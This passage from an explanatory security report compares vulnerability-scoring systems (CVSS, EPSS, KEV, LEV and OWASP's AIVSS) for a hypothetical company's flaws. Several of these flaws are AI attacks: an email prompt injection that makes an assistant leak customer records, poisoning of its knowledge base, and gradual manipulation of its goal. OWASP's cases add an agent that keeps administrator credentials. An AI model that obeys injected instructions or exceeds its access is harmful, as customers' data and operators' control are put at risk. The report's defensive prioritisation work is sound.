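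The scores varied little between attacks. Metrics with a few fixed values, like those in CVSS, were especially poor at distinguishing the attacks, while more general ones did better. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that language models need their own metrics. Their method probably made the scores more alike, because averaging three scorers' ratings and rounding the result pulls scores towards the middle. Scorers also have to guess at the damage when an attack is described in general terms, because it has no particular victim.

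In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) dealt with the second problem by imagining a specific attack for each threat. They reviewed 198 papers, listed 52 threats to systems built on language models, and rated each one using the base metrics of CVSS 3.1 and the risk rating from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Six threats were critical under OWASP's method, but none were under CVSS. The table shows those six and the threat closest to the company's email flaw.

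| Threat | CVSS 3.1 | OWASP risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Running code on the system through a prompt | 8.3, high | Critical |
| One infected agent infecting others | 7.5, high | Critical |
| An exploit carried out in several stages | 7.5, high | Critical |
| Exploiting software the model depends on | 7.5, high | Critical |
| Wasting the victim's paid usage | 6.9, medium | Critical |
| Stealing keys to other services | 5.8, medium | Critical |
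| Extracting a user's data | 3.1, low | High |

CVSS and OWASP's method measure different things, so the comparison doesn't show that CVSS underrates AI threats. OWASP's method averages eight factors for likelihood, such as the attacker's motive and how easily the victim would notice the attack, and combines the result with an average for impact. CVSS base scores leave out motive and detection. OWASP's impact average also includes whether anyone could trace the attack to a person. Without that factor, wasted usage and stolen keys would both have been rated high instead of critical.

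The last row shows how much a score depends on the imagined attack. Moia and colleagues assumed that extracting a user's data would be complex, require some action by the victim and expose only limited information. Under those assumptions, the company's email flaw would score at most 2.3 in version 4.0, not 8.7. Moia and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings reflect their own interpretations and are not exact measurements.

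The 52 threats received only 19 different CVSS scores, so many tied. Nine ways of manipulating a model through prompts all got 7.6. OWASP's method separated three of the nine and left the other six tied. Some of these ties are reasonable. If disguising a request and wrapping it in a story both get the same forbidden output from the same model, they are equally severe. The ties are a problem only if a team uses a technique's score to decide which of its products to fix. For that decision, the team has to score each product. When Moia and colleagues did this for impersonating a user, the score was 6.4 for a model on a remote server but 5.0 for one on the user's own device, because the attacker would need to get hold of the device.

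OWASP's labels can rank threats differently from the product of their likelihood and impact. Switching off some of a model's capabilities had a product of 33.1 and was rated medium, while extracting a user's data had a product of 24.4 and was rated high. This happens because the method sorts likelihood and impact into bands before combining them, so a threat with one score just above a band boundary can be rated higher than a threat with both scores just below it.

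### Severity is not risk

FIRST's user guide for CVSS states that base scores measure severity and "should not be used alone to assess risk", which is a good answer to the complaint that CVSS scores are a poor way to decide what to fix first. A base score describes a reasonable worst case for any organisation that runs the product. Each organisation is supposed to adjust it with two optional groups of metrics, and FIRST considers the fully adjusted score much closer to risk.

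The first group, the threat metrics, contains only Exploit Maturity, which can be Attacked, Proof-of-Concept or Unreported. It defaults to Attacked if nobody sets it, even though FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* puts the share of CVEs with known exploits at only 3 to 5%. The second group, the environmental metrics, lets a team replace any base value with one that fits its own network and rate how important confidentiality, integrity and availability are on the affected machine. Supplemental metrics, including whether an attack is automatable, add information without changing the score.

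Teams often see only the base score. NVD adds base metrics to CVE records but not threat or environmental ones. FIRST recommends labelling base scores CVSS-B and scores that also include threat and environmental metrics CVSS-BTE, so that readers can tell them apart. Relying on customers to add the missing metrics is only partly satisfactory, but the work is manageable for a short list of flaws.

The flaw in the model server, for example, has a base score of 9.3, which is calculated as if an attacker could reach the server from anywhere. The company's firewall blocks outsiders, so the team can change Attack Vector from Network to Adjacent, which lowers the score to 8.7. Nobody has published or reported an exploit, so the team can also set Exploit Maturity to Unreported, which lowers the score to 6.3.

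The test machine's score starts at 8.7, assuming an attacker needs a basic account on the workflow tool. Attackers have already exploited the flaw, so Exploit Maturity doesn't lower the score. The machine has no live data and nobody depends on it, so the team can set all three of its security requirements to Low, which lowers the score to 7.3.

The email flaw is harder to score. No one outside the company is known to have an exploit for it, which suggests a rating of Unreported and a score of 6.6. That would rank it below the test machine, even though the company's rough estimate of its expected loss was more than twelve times higher. But an Unreported rating is weaker evidence of safety here than it is for the model server. Many organisations run the same server software, so researchers and attackers discuss its flaws in public, and the absence of reported exploits is mildly reassuring.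 Nobody publishes exploits for one company's private assistant, and no threat intelligence service tracks them.

FIRST's rules allow for this. A scorer without reliable threat intelligence should leave Exploit Maturity undefined, which keeps the email flaw at 8.7:

| Flaw | Base score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Email | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| 5. Test machine | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| 1. Model server | 9.3 | 6.3 |

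The adjustments break the tie and move the model server from first place to third, but the email flaw stays first only because the team chose not to guess how likely an attack is.

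## Estimating whether a flaw will be exploited

For flaws with a CVE, a security team can look up whether attackers have already used the flaw and get a free daily estimate of the chance that they soon will. Only two of the company's five flaws have a CVE.

### How a flaw enters the KEV catalog

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which held 1,733 entries in early October 2026. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three criteria for adding a flaw to the catalog. The flaw must have a CVE ID, CISA must have reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and there must be a clear remedy, such as installing an update or taking the product off the network.

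CISA defines exploitation as running malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. It counts failed attempts and attacks on honeypots, which are decoy machines that defenders set up to attract attackers. It does not count scanning the internet for vulnerable machines or a researcher's demonstration, even if the code is public. A listing therefore shows that someone tried to use the flaw in a real attack, but not how often or whether they succeeded.

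CISA adds entries to the catalog within 24 hours of receiving evidence, according to SC Magazine's *CISA details Known Exploited Vulnerabilities considerations*. The evidence comes from researchers, vendors and partners, and from threat intelligence services that CISA pays for. CrowdSec's *How to prioritise CVEs by real exploitation, beyond CVSS, EPSS and KEV* (2026) points out that entries almost never leave the catalog, so some describe attacks that largely died out years ago. CrowdSec sells live attack data meant to fill that gap.

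A flaw's absence from the catalog is only weak evidence that nobody has exploited it. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) explains that CISA lists only products relevant to the US government or critical infrastructure. A broader list from the security company VulnCheck contains 4,599 CVEs, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026).

### How EPSS makes its estimate

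For each published CVE, EPSS estimates the probability that someone will observe at least one attempt to exploit it in the next 30 days. FIRST publishes new scores every day.

Security companies record exploitation attempts on their customers' networks. FIRST's volunteers combine these records with facts about each CVE, such as the vendor, the type of weakness, whether an attacker can reach it remotely, whether exploit code is available and how much people are discussing it. A machine-learning model learns which combinations of facts go with exploitation, then uses current facts to update each CVE's probability of exploitation daily. Version 3 uses about 1,400 inputs, according to SANS Internet Storm Center.

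The model is trained to predict exploitation using records of past attacks, but those records are not among its daily inputs. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives two reasons. The companies that supply the records sell them, and scores that changed with every new attack would reveal the information for free. The records are also incomplete, so the lack of a recorded attack doesn't prove that nobody has exploited a flaw. When FIRST tried including past exploitation as an input, the model gave very low scores to every flaw without a recorded attack, including those whose attacks nobody had noticed.

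Because of this design, a flaw under heavy attack today can have a modest EPSS score. FIRST advises teams to rely on evidence of exploitation over the score where such evidence exists, and to use EPSS for all other flaws. The EPSS score adds very little for the company's test machine, whose flaw attackers have already exploited.

The current version, EPSS 5, came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security, a company whose staff helped create EPSS, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that it covers more than 318,000 CVEs. On a measure of how well the model ranks exploited flaws above the others, version 5 scored 0.633, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A random ranking would score about 0.025 and a perfect one 1.

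Scores can change sharply within days. *Patch Tuesday* (Nahorney and Jastram, 2025) reported that the scores of nearly 5,000 CVEs changed by 10% or more over two days in late November 2025. A new version can also change how many flaws score above a given threshold, as Empirical Security found after the move to version 4. A team that fixes every flaw scored above 0.1 should therefore recount its workload after each new version.

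Because EPSS scores are probabilities, a team can combine them, which it can't do with CVSS scores. If a company has 50 flaws with a 2% score each, and attacks on them are independent, the chance that attackers try at least one within 30 days is

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ = 64%

An EPSS score estimates the chance that someone will observe an attempt to exploit the flaw somewhere in the world, not at this company. The model server's score therefore should not go straight into the expected-loss formula. An attacker would first have to get inside the company's network, which EPSS does not account for, and the attempt would then have to succeed.

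### Estimating whether attackers have already used a flaw

Mell, then at NIST, and Spring, of CISA, proposed a way to find flaws that may be missing from the KEV catalog. Their measure, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), uses a CVE's old EPSS scores to estimate the chance that someone has already observed an attack on it. It divides the time since the first score into 30-day windows and takes the score from the first day of each:

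LEV = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

Each *p* is one window's score, and the formula reduces the last score in proportion if that window is shorter than 30 days. One of Mell and Spring's examples is a flaw in the WordPress plugin SupportCandy. Over 20 windows, the flaw's EPSS score never rose above 0.16 and was usually around 0.05, yet its LEV is 0.70.

Mell and Spring suggest combining the three sources by giving each CVE a score of 1 if it is in the KEV catalog, and otherwise the higher of its current EPSS score and its LEV. The result mixes past and future exploitation, which is reasonable for a team that wants to fix both kinds of flaw.

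LEV's creators present it as a lower bound, because attackers who have used a flaw once are likely to use it again and EPSS doesn't account for this. But the same tendency could make LEV far too high. If 100 flaws each score 5% every month and attackers exploit the same five every time, the EPSS scores are accurate each month. After 20 months, though, LEV would be 64% for every flaw, even though attackers have used only five of them. Real attackers are less repetitive, but it still seems safer to use LEV to pick flaws to investigate than to treat it as a literal probability.

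Mell and Spring acknowledge that LEV's margin of error is unknown because the attack records needed to measure it are not public. They also found that a list of every CVE with a LEV above 0.1 would include less than 60% of the KEV catalog, so LEV cannot replace the catalog.

### Recall and precision

A rule for choosing which flaws to fix can fail by missing flaws that attackers exploit or by selecting many that they don't. Two measures capture this:

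- Recall is the share of all exploited flaws that the rule selects. FIRST calls it coverage.
- Precision is the share of the selected flaws that attackers exploited. FIRST calls it efficiency.

In 2024, FIRST and the Cyentia Institute evaluated an earlier version of EPSS. Tenable's *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits* reports that fixing every flaw with an EPSS score of at least 0.1 gave about 80% recall and 50% precision. Raising the threshold to 0.6 wasted less work but missed more exploited flaws, with about 60% recall and 80% precision.

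Heaton (2026), in *The patching rule that beats "just do the criticals"*, tested several rules on 400,837 CVEs, counting a flaw as exploited if it was in the KEV catalog:

| Rule | Flaws selected | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or above | 198,716 | 89.2% | 0.8% |
| CVSS 9 or above | 54,012 | 36.1% | 1.2% |
| EPSS 0.1 or above | 17,217 | 73.7% | 7.4% |
| EPSS 0.5 or above | 4,306 | 49.6% | 19.9% |
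| CVSS 7 or above and EPSS 0.1 or above | 13,325 | 67.6% | 8.8% |

The rule of fixing only critical flaws selects three times as many flaws as an EPSS threshold of 0.1 but catches half as many exploited ones. Heaton published the analysis in July and corrected every figure in October, after finding that a fault had left out about 180,000 records. The July version reported that the EPSS rule selected only 3,513 flaws and that more than a third of them were exploited.

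The same EPSS threshold has 50% precision in FIRST's evaluation and 7.4% in Heaton's, mostly because the two evaluations count exploitation differently. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that sensors on company networks detect attacks on around 12,000 vulnerabilities every month. The KEV catalog has 1,733 entries in total. How exploitation is counted also affects the results for the CVSS rule. Empirical Security, whose records contain more than 19,000 exploited CVEs, found that CVSS 9 or above has 9.5% precision, about eight times Heaton's figure, and 40.4% recall, which is similar to Heaton's. Precision figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare. FIRST's evaluation better tests what EPSS is designed to predict, though FIRST was evaluating its own product.

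### Scores from before the attack

Heaton used EPSS scores from October 2026, when many of the attacks had already been known for some time. Exploit code and online discussion often appear around the time of an attack, and both can raise a flaw's EPSS score. Using scores from after an attack therefore credits EPSS with information that a team would not have had when it needed to decide.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) examined monthly EPSS scores from before each flaw joined the KEV catalog. Of the 1,226 flaws in the catalog at the time of the study, only 19.9% had ever reached 0.5 before they were listed, and another 22.4% had no score. Heaton's analysis used later scores and found 49.6% of KEV flaws at 0.5 or above.

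Koscinski and colleagues concluded that EPSS is unreliable on its own. That conclusion is somewhat harsh, because a low score before an attack isn't necessarily a mistake. If 10,000 flaws each have a 1% chance of exploitation, we would expect attackers to exploit about 100 of them. A better test is whether a team with limited time would catch more exploited flaws by following EPSS than by following CVSS.

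In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) tested scoring systems on 38,368 CVEs published between mid-March and December 2025. They reconstructed each CVE's scores from 30 days after publication and left out any already in the KEV catalog. They used each system to select 5% of the CVEs, or 1,919. Over the next 180 days, 40 of the 38,368 CVEs entered the catalog. The EPSS selection included 16 of these, and the CVSS selection included five.

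Tied scores explain some of the difference. The CVSS list had 1,678 places left for 3,743 CVEs that all scored 9.8, and Martinuz and Ceravolo filled those places in order of publication. Even the best possible choice among the tied CVEs would have caught only nine of the 40.

The result for early 2026 was much less clear. Of 11 CVEs that later joined the catalog, CVSS selected four and EPSS selected three, but breaking ties differently could have given CVSS anywhere from one to five. Both tests used version 4 of EPSS, so version 5 may do better.

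The 40% recall for 2025 is far below the 74% that Heaton found, even though both EPSS lists contained roughly one CVE in 20. Part of the gap arises because the 2025 figure leaves out flaws that were already in the catalog, which are often the most obvious ones. But the 2025 figure is more relevant to a team deciding how to handle flaws that nobody is yet known to have exploited. More than half of the CVEs that later joined the catalog were on neither list, so a low EPSS score is not a good reason to leave a dangerous flaw unfixed indefinitely.

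### What is missing for AI systems

EPSS scores only published CVEs, and the KEV catalog requires one too. The company's email, knowledge-base and long-chat flaws therefore have no EPSS score, no LEV and no chance of a KEV listing:

| Flaw | KEV catalog | EPSS | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model server | Not listed | Has a score | Whether intruders could reach the server |
| 2. Email | Not eligible | No score | Test results and mail logs |
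| 3. Knowledge base | Not eligible | No score | Records of who edits which documents |
| 4. Long chat | Not eligible | No score | Chat logs |
| 5. Test machine | Eligible if there is a clear remedy | Has a score, but known attacks override it | Signs that someone has already broken in |

Some prompt injection flaws have CVEs, including those in GitLab and EmailGPT, but their EPSS scores may be too low because the sensors behind EPSS detect only the attacks they are programmed to look for. An attack on ordinary software often contains a recognisable string of code, whereas a malicious email to an AI assistant can be a polite paragraph in English. If the sensors miss such attacks, the model will be trained on data that includes few exploits of this kind of flaw. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* describes a similar bias in EPSS towards flaws that defenders commonly detect.

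CISA's definition of exploitation also fits AI flaws poorly, because it requires malicious code to run on the victim's system. The email flaw leaks customer records through tools the assistant already has, without any malicious code. Similarly, an attacker who poisons a model's training data may never run code on the victim's system.

The KEV catalog includes ordinary software flaws in AI products. CISA sorts the catalog by vendor and product and has no category for AI, so any count depends on what qualifies as an AI product. At least two entries are for tools for building agents. CISA added a flaw in Langflow in May 2025 and one in n8n, CVE-2025-68613, on 11 March 2026. Both flaws let an attacker run code on the server without manipulating a model.

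The n8n flaw, which resembles the one on the company's test machine, shows how EPSS can help with AI software. Martinuz and Ceravolo found that its EPSS score was 0.035 a week after publication and 0.638 after 30 days. CISA listed the flaw more than seven weeks later. A team that checked the score only once, in the first week, would have missed most of the rise.

MITRE, the non-profit that operates the CVE Program, also maintains ATLAS, a public collection of techniques for attacking AI systems. Its case studies cover prompt injection and poisoning whether or not the flaw has a CVE. They show which attacks are possible and what steps they involve, but not how common those attacks are. They mix real incidents with researchers' demonstrations, and nobody knows how many similar attacks went unnoticed or how many AI systems attackers left alone. If ATLAS had ten cases of prompt injection for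 every case of poisoning, prompt injection might be ten times as common, or it might just be much easier to demonstrate.

The company's own logs are more relevant, but an absence of recorded attempts doesn't rule out a high chance of one in the future. Suppose the team finds no attempts to exploit the email flaw in the past 24 months, is confident that it would have noticed any, and assumes the monthly chance of an attempt is constant. At the 95% confidence level, that monthly chance could be as high as 12%, which amounts to a 78% chance of at least one attempt in the coming year. The company's earlier estimate of a 10% chance of successful exploitation is consistent with two years without attempts, but the team cannot confirm it from the logs.

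### Less detail in the national database

Even when a flaw in AI software has a CVE, there may now be less public information about it. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has added details to only some new entries in the National Vulnerability Database. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives these as flaws in the KEV catalog, in software the US government uses, and in critical software as defined by a 2021 executive order. NIST still lists the others but marks them as not scheduled, as it did with its backlog of flaws published before March 2026.

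The details include a list of affected products. A scanner that relies on this list may fail to warn a company that it runs a vulnerable AI library (a package of ready-made code for training or running models). A widely used library may well qualify because a federal agency uses it, but a newer one popular with start-ups may not. This makes it more important for the company to keep its own list of AI libraries and versions and to follow their developers' security notices. The company can also email NIST to request details on a particular CVE.

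NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the CVE has provided one. This removes a second opinion, though many CVEs already lacked a prompt NIST score. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's 2025 data, only 19.6% of CVEs had a usable NIST score after 30 days. Another 62.8% had a score only from another source, and 17.6% had no usable score, although the study did not count CVSS 4.0 scores.

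EPSS still scores CVEs that NIST has not scheduled. But it draws partly on data from the national database, so its estimates for neglected AI libraries could become less accurate.

### How quickly attackers exploit new flaws

Attackers often start exploiting a flaw within days of its publication. In the typical case CrowdSec describes, small-scale attempts start after about a day, often just after someone publishes exploit code; several attackers are using the flaw by the second day, and automated campaigns take over within weeks.

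Martinuz and Ceravolo's counts show what this means for prediction. The table groups the CVEs they studied by how soon after publication CISA listed them:

| CVEs published | Within 7 days | 8 to 30 days | 31 to 210 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-March to December 2025 | 70 | 22 | 40 |
| January to March 2026 | 27 | 6 | 11 |

More than half of the listed flaws in each period entered the catalog within a week. A team that waits a month for EPSS scores to settle will be too late for most of them. The first-week share rose from 53% to 61%, but with only 44 listings in early 2026, the increase could easily be due to chance. Listing dates also lag behind the first attacks by an unknown amount.

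Tech Jacks Solutions reports an even shorter interval from a Qualys study of remediation records for KEV flaws. The average time to exploitation was minus seven days, so attackers were typically exploiting high-profile flaws before most companies had finished, or in many cases started, patching them. The study covers only flaws that attackers exploited, so it provides little evidence about how urgent an average CVE is.

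AI is probably making attackers faster. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This suggests that fixing familiar kinds of flaw sooner matters more than preparing for new kinds. None of these sources measures how much of the speed is due to AI, and even before AI could write exploits well, attackers were exploiting some flaws within days.

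EPSS could also become less accurate if exploits become easier to write. Published exploit code has been a useful warning sign partly because writing an exploit took skill, so people did it mainly for flaws worth attacking. If AI can write one for almost any CVE, published code will be a weaker sign that attackers are interested in a flaw. Attackers can also generate exploits privately, and version 5's improved recognition of published exploit code doesn't help with those. Retraining on newer attacks may correct some of this, but only after those attacks have happened.

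For the company, faster exploit writing matters most for the flaw in the model server, which the team scored lower mainly because no exploit was known. The team should check daily whether that is still true.

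## Scores that adjust for what an AI agent can do

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant to cover what CVSS misses about agents. It starts from a flaw's CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. The project's leader announced the current version, v0.8, on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026). In July, *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks* (Westcott, 2026) still described it as the latest.

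OWASP explains the idea with SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. In a passive reporting tool, the flaw exposes data. An agent with the same flaw might also interpret the data and email it to a competitor.

### The ten factors

An assessor scores the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. The last column of the table shows the scores for the hypothetical company's customer-service assistant.

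| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in a sandbox or on non-critical work | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 1 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can read and write within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools | 1 |
| Language | Takes structured input only | Plain language for questions and searches | Plain language drives its tools and plans | 1 |
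| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses a few narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Varies within strict limits | Varies widely, with weak limits | 1 |
| Opacity | Every decision is traceable | Logs are partial | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers within a session | Long-term memory across sessions | 1 |
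| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching between accounts | Takes on other roles as it runs | 0.5 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Part of a complex network of agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Fixed set-up | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools, or write and run code | 0 |

The assistant's ratings add up to 7. It gets a 1 for tools because it can look up any customer and email any address. It gets 0.5 for opacity because the company keeps mail and chat logs but cannot see why the model gave a particular reply. The AI workflow tool on the test machine scores 2, with half a point each for autonomy, tools, language and non-determinism.

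### From ten ratings to one score

The formula has two steps:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The first bracket is the room left between the CVSS score and 10, and the agent's capabilities determine how much of that room the uplift fills. The other two inputs have three settings each:

- The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers have exploited the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if nobody knows of an exploit.
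- The mitigation factor is 1 if defences are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong, meaning tested and reliably enforced.

The default threat multiplier is 0.97. OWASP argues that attacks on agents are often just text, so a demonstration differs little from a real attack. The default fits the company's email flaw because the company's own testers made the attack work.

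In one of OWASP's worked cases, an attacker gradually changes the goal of a long-running online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers without triggering any alarm. OWASP gives the flaw a CVSS score of 2.1 and the agent a factor sum of 6.5:

uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1

The flaw's rating rises from Low to High, and 70% of its final score is uplift. In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent rather than concentrating on patching the flaw. A company could give the agent less autonomy, fewer tools or a shorter memory, or have people check more of its work. This is good advice for prompt injection in general, since no patch fully prevents it.

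### The five flaws under AIVSS

The table assumes the company has no mitigations. The assistant's factor sum also applies to the model server, because whoever controls the server controls the assistant.

| Flaw | CVSS | Factor sum | Threat multiplier | Uplift | AIVSS | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model server | 9.3 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 9.5 | Critical |
| 2. Email | 8.7 | 7 | 0.97 | 0.9 | 9.6 | Critical |
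| 3. Knowledge base | 5.8 | 7 | 0.97 | 2.9 | 8.7 | High |
| 4. Long chat | 2.1 | 7 | 0.97 | 5.4 | 7.5 | High |
| 5. Test machine | 8.7 | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 9.0 | Critical |

The new order is better because the email flaw now comes first instead of tying with the test machine. But the AIVSS scores span only 2.1 points, compared with 7.2 for the CVSS scores. The email flaw scores just 0.6 points higher than the test machine, although the company's rough estimate of its expected loss was more than twelve times higher. The long chat now counts as High, even though the security team could reasonably hand it to another team.

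Rearranging the formula shows why the scores bunch together. With no mitigation:

10 − AIVSS = (10 − CVSS) × (1 − factor sum ÷ 10 × threat multiplier)

For a flaw in the assistant with a working exploit, the last bracket is 0.321, so each flaw's score ends up about a third as far from 10 as it started, and the gap between any two such flaws shrinks by about two thirds. Flaws in the same agent with the same exploit status therefore always keep their CVSS order. AIVSS can change the order of flaws in different agents, which is useful to a company with dozens of agents but adds little for a company with only one.

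When an agent has the maximum factor sum of 10, any flaw that attackers have exploited gets a score of 10, even one with a CVSS score of 0.1.

### OWASP's own ten cases

OWASP scores one case for each of the ten risks it considers central to agents. Seven are rated Critical and three High. Under CVSS, three are Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low.

| Case | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
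| An attacker takes over the agent that directs the others | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Injected instructions make an agent infect internal systems | 9.4 | 9 | 9.9 |
| A tampered code library takes over the agent's machine | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| An agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session | 8.7 | 8 | 9.7 |
| A deepfake is used to extort a chief executive | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| A crafted message disrupts the agents further down a chain | 7.1 | 8 | 9.4 |
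| False data makes an agent shut off a city's water | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| An insider poisons the documents a PR agent relies on | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Missing logs make an incident impossible to investigate | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| An attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

High scores are partly expected, because OWASP chose serious risks and gave every agent a factor sum of at least 6.5, while a real list would include weaker agents. OWASP also says that the uplift can significantly reshuffle the CVSS order, but in these ten cases it only breaks one tie and swaps one pair. Shutting off a city's water still ranks below extorting one executive, because the two cases get uplifts too similar to correct their CVSS order.

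### Evidence that barely moves the score

Evidence of exploitation affects only the uplift, which is small for a flaw that already has a high CVSS score. If attackers began exploiting the model server's flaw, its AIVSS score would rise only from 9.5 to 9.8, while its CVSS score with the company's adjustments would rise from 6.3 to 8.7. The long chat's AIVSS score would change much more, from 4.9 with no known exploit to 7.6 with attacks under way. News of attacks therefore changes the AIVSS score most for the flaws that do the least damage, which is the opposite of what a team needs when deciding what to fix immediately.

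Mitigations have a much larger effect. OWASP calls the CVSS score a floor to which the agent's capabilities add risk, but the mitigation factor multiplies the whole total, including the CVSS part. Since the total cannot exceed 10, no flaw with strong mitigation can score above 6.7. The model server would drop to 6.4, well below its CVSS floor of 9.3. It is reasonable for good defences to lower a score, but a single multiplier covers every kind of defence, from those that prevent the attack entirely to those that only make it somewhat harder.

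The same defence can also count in several places. Suppose the company has an employee approve each of the assistant's emails before it goes out, which should stop most leaks of customer records. The email flaw's score then depends heavily on where the assessor records the change:

| Where the assessor records the approval step | Email flaw's AIVSS |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 9.6 |
| Autonomy falls from 1 to 0 | 9.5 |
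| CVSS User Interaction changes from None to Active | 9.0 |
| Mitigation is strong | 6.4 |

This undermines OWASP's advice to restrict the agent when a flaw's score is mostly uplift, as with the long chat. If the company adopts the approval step, limits the assistant's tools and erases its memory after each session, the factor sum falls from 7 to 4.5 or 5, depending on how the assessor rates what remains. At 5, the long chat's score falls from 7.5 to 5.9, while the email flaw's falls only from 9.6 to 9.3. Yet restricting the assistant is also the main remedy for the email flaw, which a team that looked only at the uplift would miss.

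AIVSS adds few points to the email flaw's score because the CVSS score already reflects that the assistant opens mail by itself and can send out customer records. The points AIVSS does add are for autonomy and tools, so it counts both twice.

### Ten equal weights

All ten factors count equally. An agent that makes payments without approval but is otherwise harmless gets 2 points, for autonomy and tools. A read-only assistant with unpredictable wording and poor logs also gets 2, for non-determinism and opacity. Most companies would worry far more about the payment agent. OWASP publishes a table of the factors that matter most for each type of risk (for example, autonomy, tools and language for tool misuse), but the formula does not use it.

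Adding the ratings also doesn't account for how the factors interact, even though OWASP describes them as force multipliers. For example, autonomy matters much more in an agent with powerful tools than in one with none.

The ratings are ordinal, so they show order but not distance. A rating of 1 means more autonomy than 0.5, but not necessarily twice as much, and half a point of autonomy need not equal half a point of opacity. OWASP warns against averaging AIVSS scores for this reason, but the formula itself adds ten ordinal ratings and multiplies the sum. Many useful indices combine ordinal ratings in similar ways, but people usually trust them because their scores have matched outcomes, which AIVSS scores have yet to do.

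OWASP does not always follow its own definitions. In its example of a gradually changing goal, the assistant has no relevant tools, but OWASP rates it 1 for language, a rating meant for agents whose tools and plans are driven by plain language. OWASP also rates it 1 for self-modification because its goal shifts, although an agent that changes its own prompts or settings should get only 0.5. Rating both factors 0.5 would lower the final score from 7.1 (High) to 6.3 (Medium). In the deepfake example, the ratings describe the attacker's agent, whose autonomy the victim cannot restrict.

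Assessors must also decide whether to rate the agent or the attack. OWASP says the uplift is specific to each vulnerability, and it gives the agent with the tampered library a 0 for language because the attack does not involve language. A team should pick one approach and write it down, or its scores will not be comparable.

### OWASP's replies

OWASP anticipates some of these objections. It tells assessors to read the bands and ignore the decimals, so 9.4 and 9.7 are equivalent, but a difference that crosses a boundary still matters. The company's email flaw, model server and test machine therefore tie as Critical. The test machine is Critical only because its score of 8.96 rounds up to 9.0, and lowering any one of its ratings by half a point would make it High.

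Bands may also be less stable than rankings. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), which describes a method for listing and scoring agents' permissions, compared two scoring formulas with different weights. The formulas ranked agents fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order. But they gave an agent the same label, out of five, only 46% of the time. The paper recommends using the score for triage and for spotting changes, not for certification. These results come from a different scheme, but they suggest that using only the bands could discard the more reliable information.

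OWASP also describes the 0.67 mitigation factor as provisional and plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their defences work. That is reasonable for version 0.8, but it gives teams using the system now no reason to trust the current value.

The third reply is that a decision tree will accompany the score. The tree uses SSVC, a method that gives an action instead of a number. CERT/CC, a group that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, has a draft of the tree called *AIVSS*, whose introduction is still a placeholder. The draft combines evidence of exploitation, the agent's independence, and the reach of the damage. Each factor has three levels, and each of the 27 combinations leads to one of four outcomes: defer, fix on schedule, fix ahead of schedule, or fix immediately.

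Evidence of exploitation matters much more in this tree. For an agent with significant autonomy in a limited field, and a flaw that would disrupt a major business function, the outcome is:

- fix on schedule if there is no known exploit
- fix ahead of schedule if there is a public or well-known method
- fix immediately if attackers are using it

The email flaw would probably get the second outcome, since prompt injection is a well-known method. The long chat would get a scheduled fix if its effects on the business were negligible. The tree therefore separates two flaws that get similar scores under AIVSS. But it is not very selective, because only one of its 27 combinations allows a team to defer a fix.

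### Whether teams can keep the scores current

Westcott argues that most organisations cannot use AIVSS in its present form, because it requires detailed knowledge of the system as well as expertise in agents and AI security. He also doubts that anyone could keep the scores up to date. OpenAI's coding agent Codex had 555 stable releases between January and mid-July 2026. If 3% of them changed the risk, a team would have to rescore each affected flaw about 17 times. Westcott works for Spektion, which sells software that monitors what programs do as they run.

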